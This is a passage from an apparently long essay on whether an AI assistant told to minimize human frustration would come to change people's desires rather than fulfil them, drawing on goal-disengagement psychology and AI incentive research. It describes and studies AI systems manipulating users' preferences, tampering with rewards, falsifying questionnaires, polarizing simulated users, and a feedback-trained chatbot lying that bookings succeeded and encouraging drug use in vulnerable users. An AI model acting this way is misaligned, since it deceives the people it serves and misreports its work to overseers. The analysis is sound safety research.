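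In *The impact of current failures on predicted well-being for future success*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that people who had just failed expected less well-being from future success than people who had just succeeded, but only when they thought the task was important. The researchers gave 407 people questions such as estimating weights, then gave them false scores. Some participants believed that the questions measured intelligence and would predict how well they did in life. Among them, those given high scores predicted a well-being of 9.50 out of 10 if they scored high again, while those given low scores predicted 8.42 for a future high score. Among people who thought they were doing a fun quiz, the scores made no clear difference, with predictions of 8.45 after a high score and 8.65 after a low one.

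People with low scores made similar predictions whether they thought they had failed an intelligence test or a quiz. Most of the difference came from people who believed they had done well on an intelligence test and looked forward to doing well again. Some of what looks like sour grapes may therefore be an effect of success rather than failure. That can't explain why Sjåstad's participants were happier than they had predicted, but Hou and colleagues did not measure how anyone felt after a real success.

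People also adjust their opinions of outcomes they haven't personally failed to bring about. For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost questioned 288 people before the US presidential election between George W. Bush and Al Gore, and 203 students in a second study. The more likely an outcome seemed, the more desirable people judged it, but only if they felt involved in the issue. Here too, they may have changed what they said about the outcome more than what they wanted.

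People seem less likely to devalue a goal after failing if they strongly desired it. Sjåstad explains in an interview, *Why do we give up so easily?* (Folkestad, 2017), that participants who were highly motivated at the start did not devalue the goal when they failed. They still thought, correctly, that a top score would be wonderful. If this holds outside the laboratory, sour grapes will give the least relief to the most frustrated people.

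### Letting go and taking up something new

Psychologists mostly use questionnaires to study how people give up goals in real life. Later studies followed the approach of *Adaptive self-regulation of unattainable goals* (Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues, 2003), which used samples of 115 students, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. The paper distinguishes goal disengagement, which is letting go of an unattainable goal, from goal reengagement, which is taking up a new one.

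In a 2019 meta-analysis, Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath combined more than 30 samples with 7,241 participants in total. The correlation with well-being was 0.08 for letting go of goals and 0.19 for taking up new ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a much larger review, *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025), Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues collected 235 studies, including some on people's general flexibility about their goals. They analysed well-being, such as life satisfaction, separately from ill-being, such as depression and anxiety.

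| Tendency | Correlation with well-being | Correlation with ill-being |
|---|---|---|
| Letting go of goals | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.12 |
| Taking up new goals | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| Flexibility about goals | 0.33 | −0.27 |

People who let go easily are slightly less distressed than others, but no happier or more satisfied. Differences in letting go account for only about 1.4% of the differences in ill-being between people (the squared correlation), and differences in taking up new goals account for about 6.5% of the differences in well-being. People who let go easily also had slightly worse physical and social functioning, though this result was barely statistically significant.

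The questionnaire most of these researchers used doesn't show whether people have stopped wanting what they gave up. Participants rate how well various statements describe them when they have to stop pursuing an important goal. One statement, which appears in *Demographic and Social-Cognitive Factors Associated with Weight Loss in Overweight, Pre-diabetic Participants*, is "it is easy for me to reduce my effort toward the goal". Others are about giving up commitment, which is closer to desire, but participants are always rating how they think they generally respond. Dana could stop visiting estate agents and agree that she finds it easy to reduce her effort, but still long for the sea. Riddell and colleagues cite theorists who think that people like her will be worse off if they abandon a goal in practice but remain attached to it.

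The figures seem to support only part of antifrustrationism. Losing a desire appears to remove something bad without adding anything good, as antifrustrationists would expect. But they also believe that gaining a satisfied desire adds nothing, and people who take up new goals report better lives, with more sense of purpose and more satisfaction. A symmetric theorist would expect this, at least if the new goals go well. It also fits McMahan's claim that we need new desires to replace the ones we use up. An antifrustrationist could answer that the new goals served an older wish for a sense of purpose. She could also object that the questionnaires measure how people feel about their lives, which isn't what her theory is about, but then she couldn't cite the lower distress of people who let go of goals as evidence for her view.

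These correlations don't show whether changing one's goals makes people feel better. Someone with money and good friends may find it easier both to start again and to be happy. Well-being may also help people change goals. Haase et al. (2021) found that people with higher well-being later became better at taking up new goals, though not at letting go of old ones. The correlations could also understate the benefit of letting go. *Depressive symptoms can be useful* (2009), a study that followed adolescent girls over time, tested the idea that low mood helps people abandon unattainable goals and that their mood then improves. If so, a survey taken at a single moment will include some people who are letting go because they are miserable.

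Riddell and colleagues repeated their analysis using only longitudinal studies and experiments, which made up about 36% of the total. The results hardly changed. The correlation was −0.12 between letting go and ill-being, and 0.29 between new goals and well-being. This makes it less likely that the associations only reflect people's mood on the day they filled in the forms. But following people for a year doesn't rule out the influence of money or friends. The researchers also rate the evidence overall as low to moderate in quality, partly because of signs of publication bias.

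Results also vary widely between studies. *Goal adjustment and well-being after an acquired brain injury* found that people with brain injuries who gave up goals more easily were less satisfied with their lives, while those who took up new goals were more satisfied. Perhaps people who give up the many goals an injury puts out of reach are left with too little to pursue, although low satisfaction might also lead people to give up goals.

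The desires that matter most to people seem to be the hardest to lower. Riddell and colleagues cite research showing that people find it harder to drop goals that reflect their own interests and values than goals they pursue under pressure. An exercise called mental contrasting may help people let go of goals they doubt they can reach. A person imagines the future she wants and then the obstacles in her way, which tends to make her try less hard if she doubts she will succeed and harder if she expects to. If Dana thought she had a good chance of finding a house by the sea, the exercise would probably make her look harder. *Mental Contrasting and the Self-Regulation of Responding to Negative Feedback* (Kappes, Oettingen and Pak, 2012) reports four studies of how the exercise affects people's responses to bad news about their progress. Participants who did it took in more of the criticism,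 and the criticism did less harm to their view of their own competence. This suggests that people don't have to disparage a goal, as Sjåstad's participants did, to protect their opinion of themselves.

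## How an AI told to minimize frustration comes to change people instead of the world

People choose to use exercises like mental contrasting, and the effects seem modest. An AI system that talked to someone every day might change her desires much more. A system's objective is the quantity that its designers build or train it to maximize or minimize. If the system could do better on its objective by changing her, it would have a reason to do so, even if nobody intended it.

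Suppose a company gives Dana an AI assistant whose objective is to minimize her frustration. The company could choose this objective without having heard of antifrustrationism, since leaving customers with few unmet wants sounds like good service. The assistant's actions can affect both Dana's circumstances and her desires, and her frustration depends on how well the two match. If the assistant's score depends on the desires she has after it has acted, it can improve the score by changing those desires, as well as by finding houses and explaining Portuguese verbs. The objective doesn't specify which of these methods the company intended.

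### What the assistant does on a budget

The assistant's choice depends on the resources each option takes. Suppose that getting Dana a house by the sea takes 6 units, teaching her Portuguese takes 4, and removing any one of her preferences takes 1. The assistant has 5 units. Dana still wants to live by the sea (strength 3), to speak Portuguese (strength 2) and for nobody to edit her preferences (strength 4). Her daughter is well. The table shows how much frustration each plan would leave.

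| Plan | Cost | Momentary count | Lasting count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach her Portuguese | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Extinguish both frustrated wishes | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Teach her Portuguese and extinguish her wish for the sea | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Extinguish her wish not to be edited, then both frustrated wishes | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The assistant can't afford the house, so the most it can do to satisfy Dana's preferences is teach her Portuguese. On the momentary count, which includes only the preferences she has at the time, removing three preferences is cheaper and reduces her frustration more. On the lasting count, which still includes preferences she has lost, every plan that removes one is worse than doing nothing, so the assistant teaches her Portuguese.

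Even if removing each preference took as much as 2.5 units, the assistant would still choose removal on the momentary count. It could then remove only two preferences, but removing the wish not to be edited and the wish for the sea would leave 2 units of frustration, compared with 3 after the lessons. It would start teaching only if each removal took more than 2.5 units.

A larger budget might not help either. With 10 units, the assistant could bring Dana's frustration to zero by providing both the house and the lessons, without changing her preferences. But if it also served other people in Dana's position, it could instead spend 9 units to bring the frustration of three of them to zero by removing their preferences.

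The lasting count prevents all this, but it still gives the assistant a reason to influence what Dana wants, because it includes only desires that she has had at some point. Suppose the assistant has taught her Portuguese and has 1 unit left. It predicts that she will soon visit a harbour and start longing for a boat she could never afford, with strength 4. If it can keep her away from the harbour for 1 unit, it will prevent 4 units of frustration on either count. This would also respect her wish that nobody edit her preferences, since she would never have wanted the boat in the first place.

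### Control incentives

The assistant has what computer scientists call an instrumental control incentive to change Dana. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. A diagram contains the system's decision, its utility (the score it tries to maximize) and other variables, such as a person's opinions.

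To test whether the system has such an incentive on a variable, we start with an optimal decision. We then imagine that the variable takes the value it would have had under some other decision, while the actual decision keeps all its other effects. If this changes the expected utility, influencing the variable matters to the system's score. The system has an instrumental control incentive if this is true of every optimal way of deciding.

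The assistant's best plan leaves Dana with no frustration on the momentary count. Suppose it carries out the plan, but Dana's desires are what they would have been if it had done nothing. She would still want the sea and Portuguese and have neither, so her frustration would be at least 5. The assistant's success therefore depends on its effect on her desires.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision to the utility through that variable. Their example is a system that recommends posts and tries to maximize clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what he clicks on. If an emotional person's clicks are easier to predict, the system might get more of them by showing him posts that stir up strong emotions.

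In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that this incentive depends on two links: the posts have to affect the user's opinions, and his changed opinions have to affect the system's score. They don't think designers can do much about the first link. Kanwal and Tran (2026) would agree, since they argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form their preferences partly through interacting with technology, so no such system is neutral. In Dana's case, the first link exists as soon as the assistant starts talking to her, and the second exists because its score depends on her later desires.

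Designers have more control over the second link. If they cut it, the assistant will have no incentive to change Dana's desires or to preserve them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) argues that this is often what we should want, because people's preferences also change for good reasons, such as hearing a good argument. An assistant with an incentive to preserve Dana's desires might try to keep such arguments from her.

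A path in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. On the lasting count, there is still a path from Dana's later desires to the total, because any new frustrated desire would increase the total. Yet the assistant would gain nothing by removing her wish for the sea. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. The diagram for Dana's assistant would look the same if removing a preference carried a penalty of 100 units instead of 1, although the assistant would behave quite differently.

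### Reward functions that the system can influence

Another formal account focuses on whose judgment the score should reflect. Computer scientists usually describe planning with a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function determines how many points the system gets. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the reward function is fixed. In its model, a person has a "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines how she evaluates what the system does. Each action can change both the state of the world and her cognitive state.

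In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Suppose it is scored at each step by how Bob evaluates that step at the time, which they call real-time reward. Bob strongly dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so showing them to him earns −100 points. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later showing at 100. The system breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead after three, so if it plans at least three steps ahead, it will convert Bob and keep him converted.

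The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing them. The system can't do what both consider best, so someone has to decide which Bob it should serve. Carroll and colleagues add that the mathematics alone may not settle this, because the influence can seem desirable if we tell a different story about the same numbers. Zinke had a similar difficulty distinguishing the preference adjustment machine from parents who encourage their daughter to paint.

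Real-time reward corresponds to the momentary count, because it uses the preferences a person has at each moment. Final reward, Carroll and colleagues' term for judging everything by the preferences a person ends up with, gives the system even more freedom. Converting Bob is then worthwhile after a single step, because the converted Bob doesn't object to having been converted. Similarly, if Dana ended up with no preferences, no frustration would count against an assistant judged by her final preferences, not even the frustration she felt before it changed her.

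Designers can adopt objectives like these without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time are in effect maximizing real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They also compare final reward to the usual method of training chatbots, in which people look back at a chatbot's answers and pick the ones they prefer.

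### Planning further ahead

Bob's example also shows why a system's planning horizon, or how far ahead it plans, matters. Changing someone often has a downside at first and benefits that last as long as the change does. The further ahead a system plans, the more of those benefits it takes into account.

Suppose, ignoring the budget, that removing Dana's three preferences takes a month. During that month she still has them all, and the assistant is violating her wish not to be edited, so her frustration is 9 instead of 5. After that it is 0. If the assistant plans only one month ahead, it will leave her alone, because 5 is less than 9. If it plans two months ahead, it will change her, because her total frustration would be 9 instead of 10, and over a year it would be 9 instead of 60.

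Fulfilling desires usually takes time as well. Even if the assistant could give Dana the house and fluent Portuguese for free, but only after two years, she would accumulate 120 units of frustration in the meantime. The difference between 120 and 9 gives the assistant a strong reason to change her desires even when it could fulfil all of them.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has only two possible reward functions, the system's actions have predictable effects, and the change is permanent. Suppose the system could earn a higher average reward in the long run by changing the person than it could without changing her. Then, if it uses real-time reward and plans far enough ahead, its best plan will always involve changing her, because however much reward it loses at first, the steady advantage afterward will eventually make up for it.

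This condition is easy to meet for a system that minimizes frustration. If it can permanently remove all of a person's desires, her frustration will be zero from then on, and no other plan can do better. So the condition holds for everyone whose frustration the system couldn't otherwise keep at zero, which is probably almost everyone.

A short planning horizon isn't always safer. Some kinds of influence benefit a system only in the short term. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, so a system that plans further ahead will avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A short horizon rules out schemes that take many steps, but a system can sometimes influence people in a single step. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022),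 a recommender trained to plan ahead drove users' preferences towards one spot, and a short-sighted one did the same, but less strongly.

Planning further ahead would also discourage a clumsy attempt to change Dana, if the change would wear off and leave her angry. But it wouldn't discourage a thorough and permanent change, because afterwards she would have no desires for the assistant to frustrate.

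### Minimizing frustration and maximizing satisfaction

An AI told to satisfy people's preferences, rather than to minimize frustration, can also have a reason to change people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain about what those preferences are. But in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) warns that because people's preferences change with experience, such a machine might gradually mould those preferences to make them "easier to satisfy". The machine would then be producing adaptive preferences on purpose. Russell compares this moulding to the way culture and propaganda shape people's preferences so that they comply with those in power.

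Russell describes a related problem with social media in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. An algorithm that maximizes clicks can get more of them by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. An objective can create this incentive without mentioning desires, as long as it depends on something that people's desires affect.

A system that maximizes satisfaction may also remove desires. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice wants to eat more healthily and asks her AI assistant to refuse any requests she makes for unhealthy food. But the assistant has been trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

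But a system that maximizes satisfaction also has an incentive to implant desires, which a frustration minimizer lacks. Suppose Dana's assistant maximizes her score on the symmetric view. She starts with a score of 4, because her satisfied preferences have a total strength of 9 and her frustrated ones a total strength of 5. Teaching her Portuguese would take 4 units and raise the score by 4, and the house would take 6 units and raise it by 6, so fulfilling either desire gains 1 point per unit. If the assistant can use 1 unit to implant a desire of strength 20, such as the desire that the Earth have a single moon, it gains 20 points per unit. It would therefore do best to spend its whole budget on five such desires, which would give Dana a score of 104.

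Dana would then be passionately interested in five facts of astronomy and still want to live by the sea. The assistant would have left her old wishes frustrated because there were easier ways to score points. It also wouldn't have violated her wish that nobody change her existing preferences.

A frustration minimizer would never implant desires, since doing so can't lower frustration and might increase it. Instead, it has an incentive to remove all of a person's desires. On the momentary count, removing Dana's three preferences uses 3 of the assistant's 5 units and brings her current frustration to zero. But her wish for her daughter to be well could still be frustrated later, so if only Dana's preferences matter, the assistant should use its fourth unit to remove that wish. It could use the fifth to make her less likely to form new desires.

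This result is specific to antifrustrationism because it depends on satisfied desires being worth nothing. A satisfaction maximizer would lose points by removing Dana's concern for her daughter. A frustration minimizer can also reach its lowest possible score by removing all of people's desires, while a satisfaction maximizer can always improve its score by implanting more or stronger desires, unless the number or strength of a person's desires is limited.

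Killing Dana painlessly would also score zero on the momentary count, and it would guarantee that she never formed another desire. Her daughter would presumably want her back, but the assistant could use another unit to remove that wish. Killing Dana might even take fewer resources in the long run, since a person who wants nothing still needs food and care to stay alive. A satisfaction maximizer would have more reason to keep her alive, at least while keeping her satisfied took fewer resources than satisfying someone else.

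So replacing one objective with the other would change how the assistant interferes with people's desires but wouldn't remove its incentive to interfere. Both objectives depend on preferences that the assistant can change.

### Altering the reports

So far, the assistant has had exact information about what Dana wants and whether she has it. A real system would have to rely on evidence, such as her complaints, ratings or questionnaire answers. If its score depends on that evidence, it can improve the score by altering the evidence, without changing the world or Dana's desires.

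*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in systems that learn by earning rewards. Such a system has a reason to cause any event that it can cause and that would increase the reward it observes. It can therefore have a reason to tamper with the program that calculates the reward, the feedback that people give, or the information that the program receives.

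In one example, a simulated agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the agent's reward program starts out rewarding rocks and penalizing diamonds. The agent can visit a simulated user, who would correct the mistake. It can also step on squares that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. A standard agent that plans optimally will make sure both rewards are +1, then collect both rocks and diamonds.

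Dana's assistant might have several ways to tamper with its evidence. It could falsify her answers or phrase its questions so that she plays down what she is missing. It could also praise her clumsy Portuguese until she believed she was fluent. She would then stop reporting a frustrated wish, although she still had the wish and couldn't speak the language. If falsifying the whole questionnaire took 1 unit and removing three preferences took 3, the assistant would choose to falsify the questionnaire, since its recorded score would be zero either way.

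If the assistant falsified the questionnaire, Dana's actual frustration would still be 5, so an antifrustrationist would say that the assistant had failed. Better measurement, such as checking whether Dana can hold a conversation in Portuguese, would help prevent the falsification. Antifrustrationists can't make the same objection if the assistant removes her desires, because her frustration on the momentary count would then really be zero, and a perfect measurement would confirm this. Better measurement might even make matters worse, because an assistant that could no longer fake its results would have more reason to change Dana.

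### When the argument applies

A system that has a reason to change people won't necessarily do so. The argument's first assumption is that the system can change people's desires more easily than it can fulfil them, which is often false today. If Ann wants an apple, it is much easier to bring her one than to make her stop wanting it. Psychologists have also found that the desires people care about most seem to be the hardest to weaken, although their experiments didn't involve a persuasive machine that knew the participants well.

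The argument also requires that the system plan far enough ahead to benefit from changing people's desires, or that its training reward it over a long enough period. The system doesn't need to understand what a desire is. A system that learns by trial and error might find that certain remarks lead to fewer complaints later, and make those remarks more often. Carroll and colleagues point out that, for such a system, the way people's preferences change is just another part of the environment that affects its reward.

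Finally, the argument assumes that nothing else stops the system. An assistant might also have instructions never to manipulate anyone, or a supervisor who would notice if Dana suddenly lost interest in the sea. A high penalty for manipulation could also be enough, since Dana's assistant would choose the lessons if the penalty for removing a preference were more than 2.5 units. The section on objectives and rules covers how well such measures might work.

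These assumptions could hold for some people but not others. The assistant has most to gain from changing desires that are expensive to fulfil, so it would be more likely to bring Ann her apple than to find Dana a house. If one system served a whole population on a fixed budget, it would have the strongest incentive to change the people who lacked the most, because their desires would usually cost the most to fulfil.

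## Evidence on whether AI systems change what people want

Nobody seems to have deployed an AI system whose objective is to minimize human frustration, so the evidence about what one would do is indirect. It comes from recommender systems and chatbots with other objectives, and some of it involves only simulated users.

The studies also measure different things. Suppose Dana's assistant talks to her about living by the sea. She might come to think that coastal towns are damp and overpriced (a change of opinion), stop visiting estate agents (a change of behaviour), or stop wanting to live there (a change of desire). Only the change of desire would reduce her frustration. The three often occur together, but evidence of one isn't evidence of the others.

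Most researchers measure opinions or behaviour rather than desires. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) says that companies also focus on behaviour, using recommender systems to influence what people click on or buy, and that people's preferences may change as a side effect. This is plausible, since people in the choice-blindness experiments came to prefer faces they only thought they had chosen. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that outsiders need the owner's permission to study a recommender in use, and owners rarely give it because the findings might damage their reputation.

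### Simulated users whose tastes can change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* uses simulated users who choose from a series of recommendations. The researchers know exactly what each user wants because they programmed it. The users' tastes drift towards whatever they expect the system to show them, so the users resemble Elster's fox. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

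The table shows how well the items users chose matched three sets of preferences. The last column uses the preferences users would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which the researchers treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
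| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

Judged by what users wanted at each moment, the recommender that planned ahead did 31% better than the short-sighted one. Judged by what they wanted at the start, its recommendations were worth slightly less than nothing. A company that recorded only engagement would see the first result and not the second. (The researchers also trained recommenders with a penalty for such shifts, which the section on objectives and rules discusses.)

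Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a more elaborate strategy. Their system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned rewards for clicks. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%.

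The system learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they clicked on more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on simulated users it had not been trained on. It showed centrists what they already liked, because nothing it showed them would change their habits.

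The polarizing strategy earned the system little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a simpler one that recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The simpler strategy earned similar rewards, although its random phase would have polarized some users by accident. Yet when the researchers repeated the training, the system kept learning the polarizing strategy. So a system may learn to change people even if it could do about as well without changing them.

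These simulations show that a system can discover how to exploit changeable tastes, but not that real tastes change so easily, because the researchers built the changes in. In the 2022 paper, the researchers acknowledge choosing a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their assumption on studies of polarization on social media, but call it greatly simplified. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, although only the chance of a click changes in their simulation. A person might click on more left-wing articles because they want different policies, or just because they are angrier.

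### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied chatbots instead of recommenders. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model its developer had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further to get users' approval. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down.

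In one set of conversations, users talked about their problems as they might to a therapist. Some were tempted to take drugs or steal, and gave the chatbot better feedback if it encouraged them. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds of training. When the researchers made only 2% of users respond this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what it knew about them and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

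Another set of conversations closely resembles the choice between fulfilling a desire and changing it. Users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the failure. They tended to give poor feedback if the chatbot admitted that something had gone wrong, so it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, or to carry on as if it hadn't tried yet. Sometimes it questioned whether the user should travel at all, for example because of the weather in New York.

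Lying to the traveller improves the chatbot's feedback but leaves her desire frustrated, while talking her out of the trip may end the desire itself. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. Dana's assistant would face a similar choice if it could no longer falsify her questionnaire.

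However, a language model simulated the traveller's replies and ratings. A real person who decided not to book might still want to see New York. Williams and colleagues therefore showed that a chatbot can learn to discourage a request it can't fulfil. They did not show that discouraging the request removes the desire behind it.

The researchers' results also show that a chatbot can start to influence what people want without planning far ahead. They trained it on conversations of only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not make the chatbot noticeably more harmful. They found similar behaviour in larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, but none of their experiments involved real users.

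### Changing people's opinions

AI systems are good at persuading real people who have agreed to a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand and could win £1,000. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from providing more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and keep its messages as short as theirs.

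In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). But political advertising probably changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on similar research.

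People in such experiments discuss an assigned topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited American voters to use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

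Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert argument and 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although the effect on a broader three-question measure was barely statistically significant.

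Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in studies, we should be able to see the effects, and we don't. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI's lab advantage over professionals carries over to ordinary life, but warns that persuasive ability is surprisingly hard to measure.

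A change of opinion about basic income may not be a change of desire. Someone who supports the policy wants it, but presumably as a means to something else, such as security or fairness. A chatbot that convinces her it would cause inflation may change her view of the policy without changing what she wants from it. This fits the finding that AI persuades largely by supplying information, since information can easily show that a means won't work. It is less clear how information would stop Dana from wanting to live by the sea for its own sake.

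*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If Dana gave up the sea because a chatbot had given her good reasons, few people would object, and on Parfit's suggestion her old wish might no longer count. But chatbots can also persuade people with bad reasons. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with AI models. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower people's belief in it, and people trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy than after hearing the case against. The case for the conspiracy became much less effective when the researchers told the models to use only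 accurate information.

### Changing what people do and want

Costello and colleagues also found that changing people's opinions does not always change their behaviour. They asked participants to write mock social media posts. The AI's arguments against a conspiracy theory had a large effect on these posts, while its arguments for one had little effect, even though they had changed what participants believed.

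In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Donations are better evidence of a chatbot's influence on behaviour than questionnaire answers are. But they don't show that the donors acquired a new desire. The donors may have wanted children to be safe all along, and the chatbot may have convinced them that a donation would help. Even on the action-based theory of desire, a donor's behaviour can change because her beliefs about what will help have changed.

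Research on companion chatbots comes closer to measuring desires. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. People who had talked to relationship-seeking versions expressed stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.83 percentage points after allowing for their earlier answers. Moderately relationship-seeking versions had the largest effect.

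An intention to seek AI companionship is not quite a desire for it, because someone may plan to use a companion chatbot to help her sleep without wanting its company for its own sake. But people who felt more distress at being separated from the AI also had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship, which suggests attachment and not just a favourable opinion of the product. This was a correlation, and lonelier people might score higher on both measures. On average, there was no clear difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the AI in whether people said goodbye to it, which is one behavioural sign of attachment.

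*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) treated desire as a cause instead of an effect. It assigned some people to talk to the chatbot Replika, and tested whether people who wanted more social connection would be more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and whether it would then affect their social lives more. Testing the argument about Dana's assistant would instead require measuring people's desires before and after the conversations, and checking whether any change lasted.

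### Whether influence is cheap

The argument about Dana's assistant was based on the assumption that it could easily influence her. Experiments so far suggest that AI systems can influence people easily in some circumstances but not in others.

To be persuaded, people have to receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to compare the cost of persuading voters through chatbots and through ordinary campaigning. In a study by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that covertly tried to persuade people about basic income had little success at either step. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered it. Even among those who did receive the argument, views shifted by an estimated 0.068 standard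 deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

The first step would be easier for Dana's assistant, because few people bring up basic income, but they constantly tell an assistant what they want so that it can help them. If Dana asks about houses by the sea, the assistant can discuss whether she would really like living there without changing the subject or arousing suspicion. It could also discuss this at length, whereas the chatbot in the field experiment devoted a median of 54 words to basic income in covert conversations, compared with 212 in open ones.

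Even weak influence can be cost-effective if talking takes almost no resources. The open conversation moved opinion by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12% of its length. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one conversation takes Dana's assistant 0.1 units and weakens her wish for the sea by 12%, from 3 to 2.64. The assistant would reduce her frustration by 3.6 per unit spent, compared with 0.5 per unit for teaching her Portuguese. (This assumes that she doesn't regard being argued with as having her preferences edited, which would add 4.)

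But one conversation would reduce Dana's frustration by only 0.36, while the Portuguese lessons would reduce it by 2. With a budget of 5 units, the assistant would do best to do both. It would abandon the lessons only if further conversations kept weakening her desires, and the field experiment gives no evidence that the effects of covert arguments accumulate in this way. So if desires were about as easy to change as opinions on basic income, the assistant might weaken the desires it lacked the budget to satisfy while still satisfying those it could.

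Strong desires may well be harder to change than opinions on basic income, a topic Velez and colleagues chose because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change. The open conversation had, if anything, a smaller effect on people with stronger views, though this depended on how the researchers analysed the data. That would fit the psychological research on giving up goals.

Influence can also lose a company users. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. The differences were only about 0.12 standard deviations, but they were larger than the change in opinion the company would have been paying for.

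### Whether the effects last

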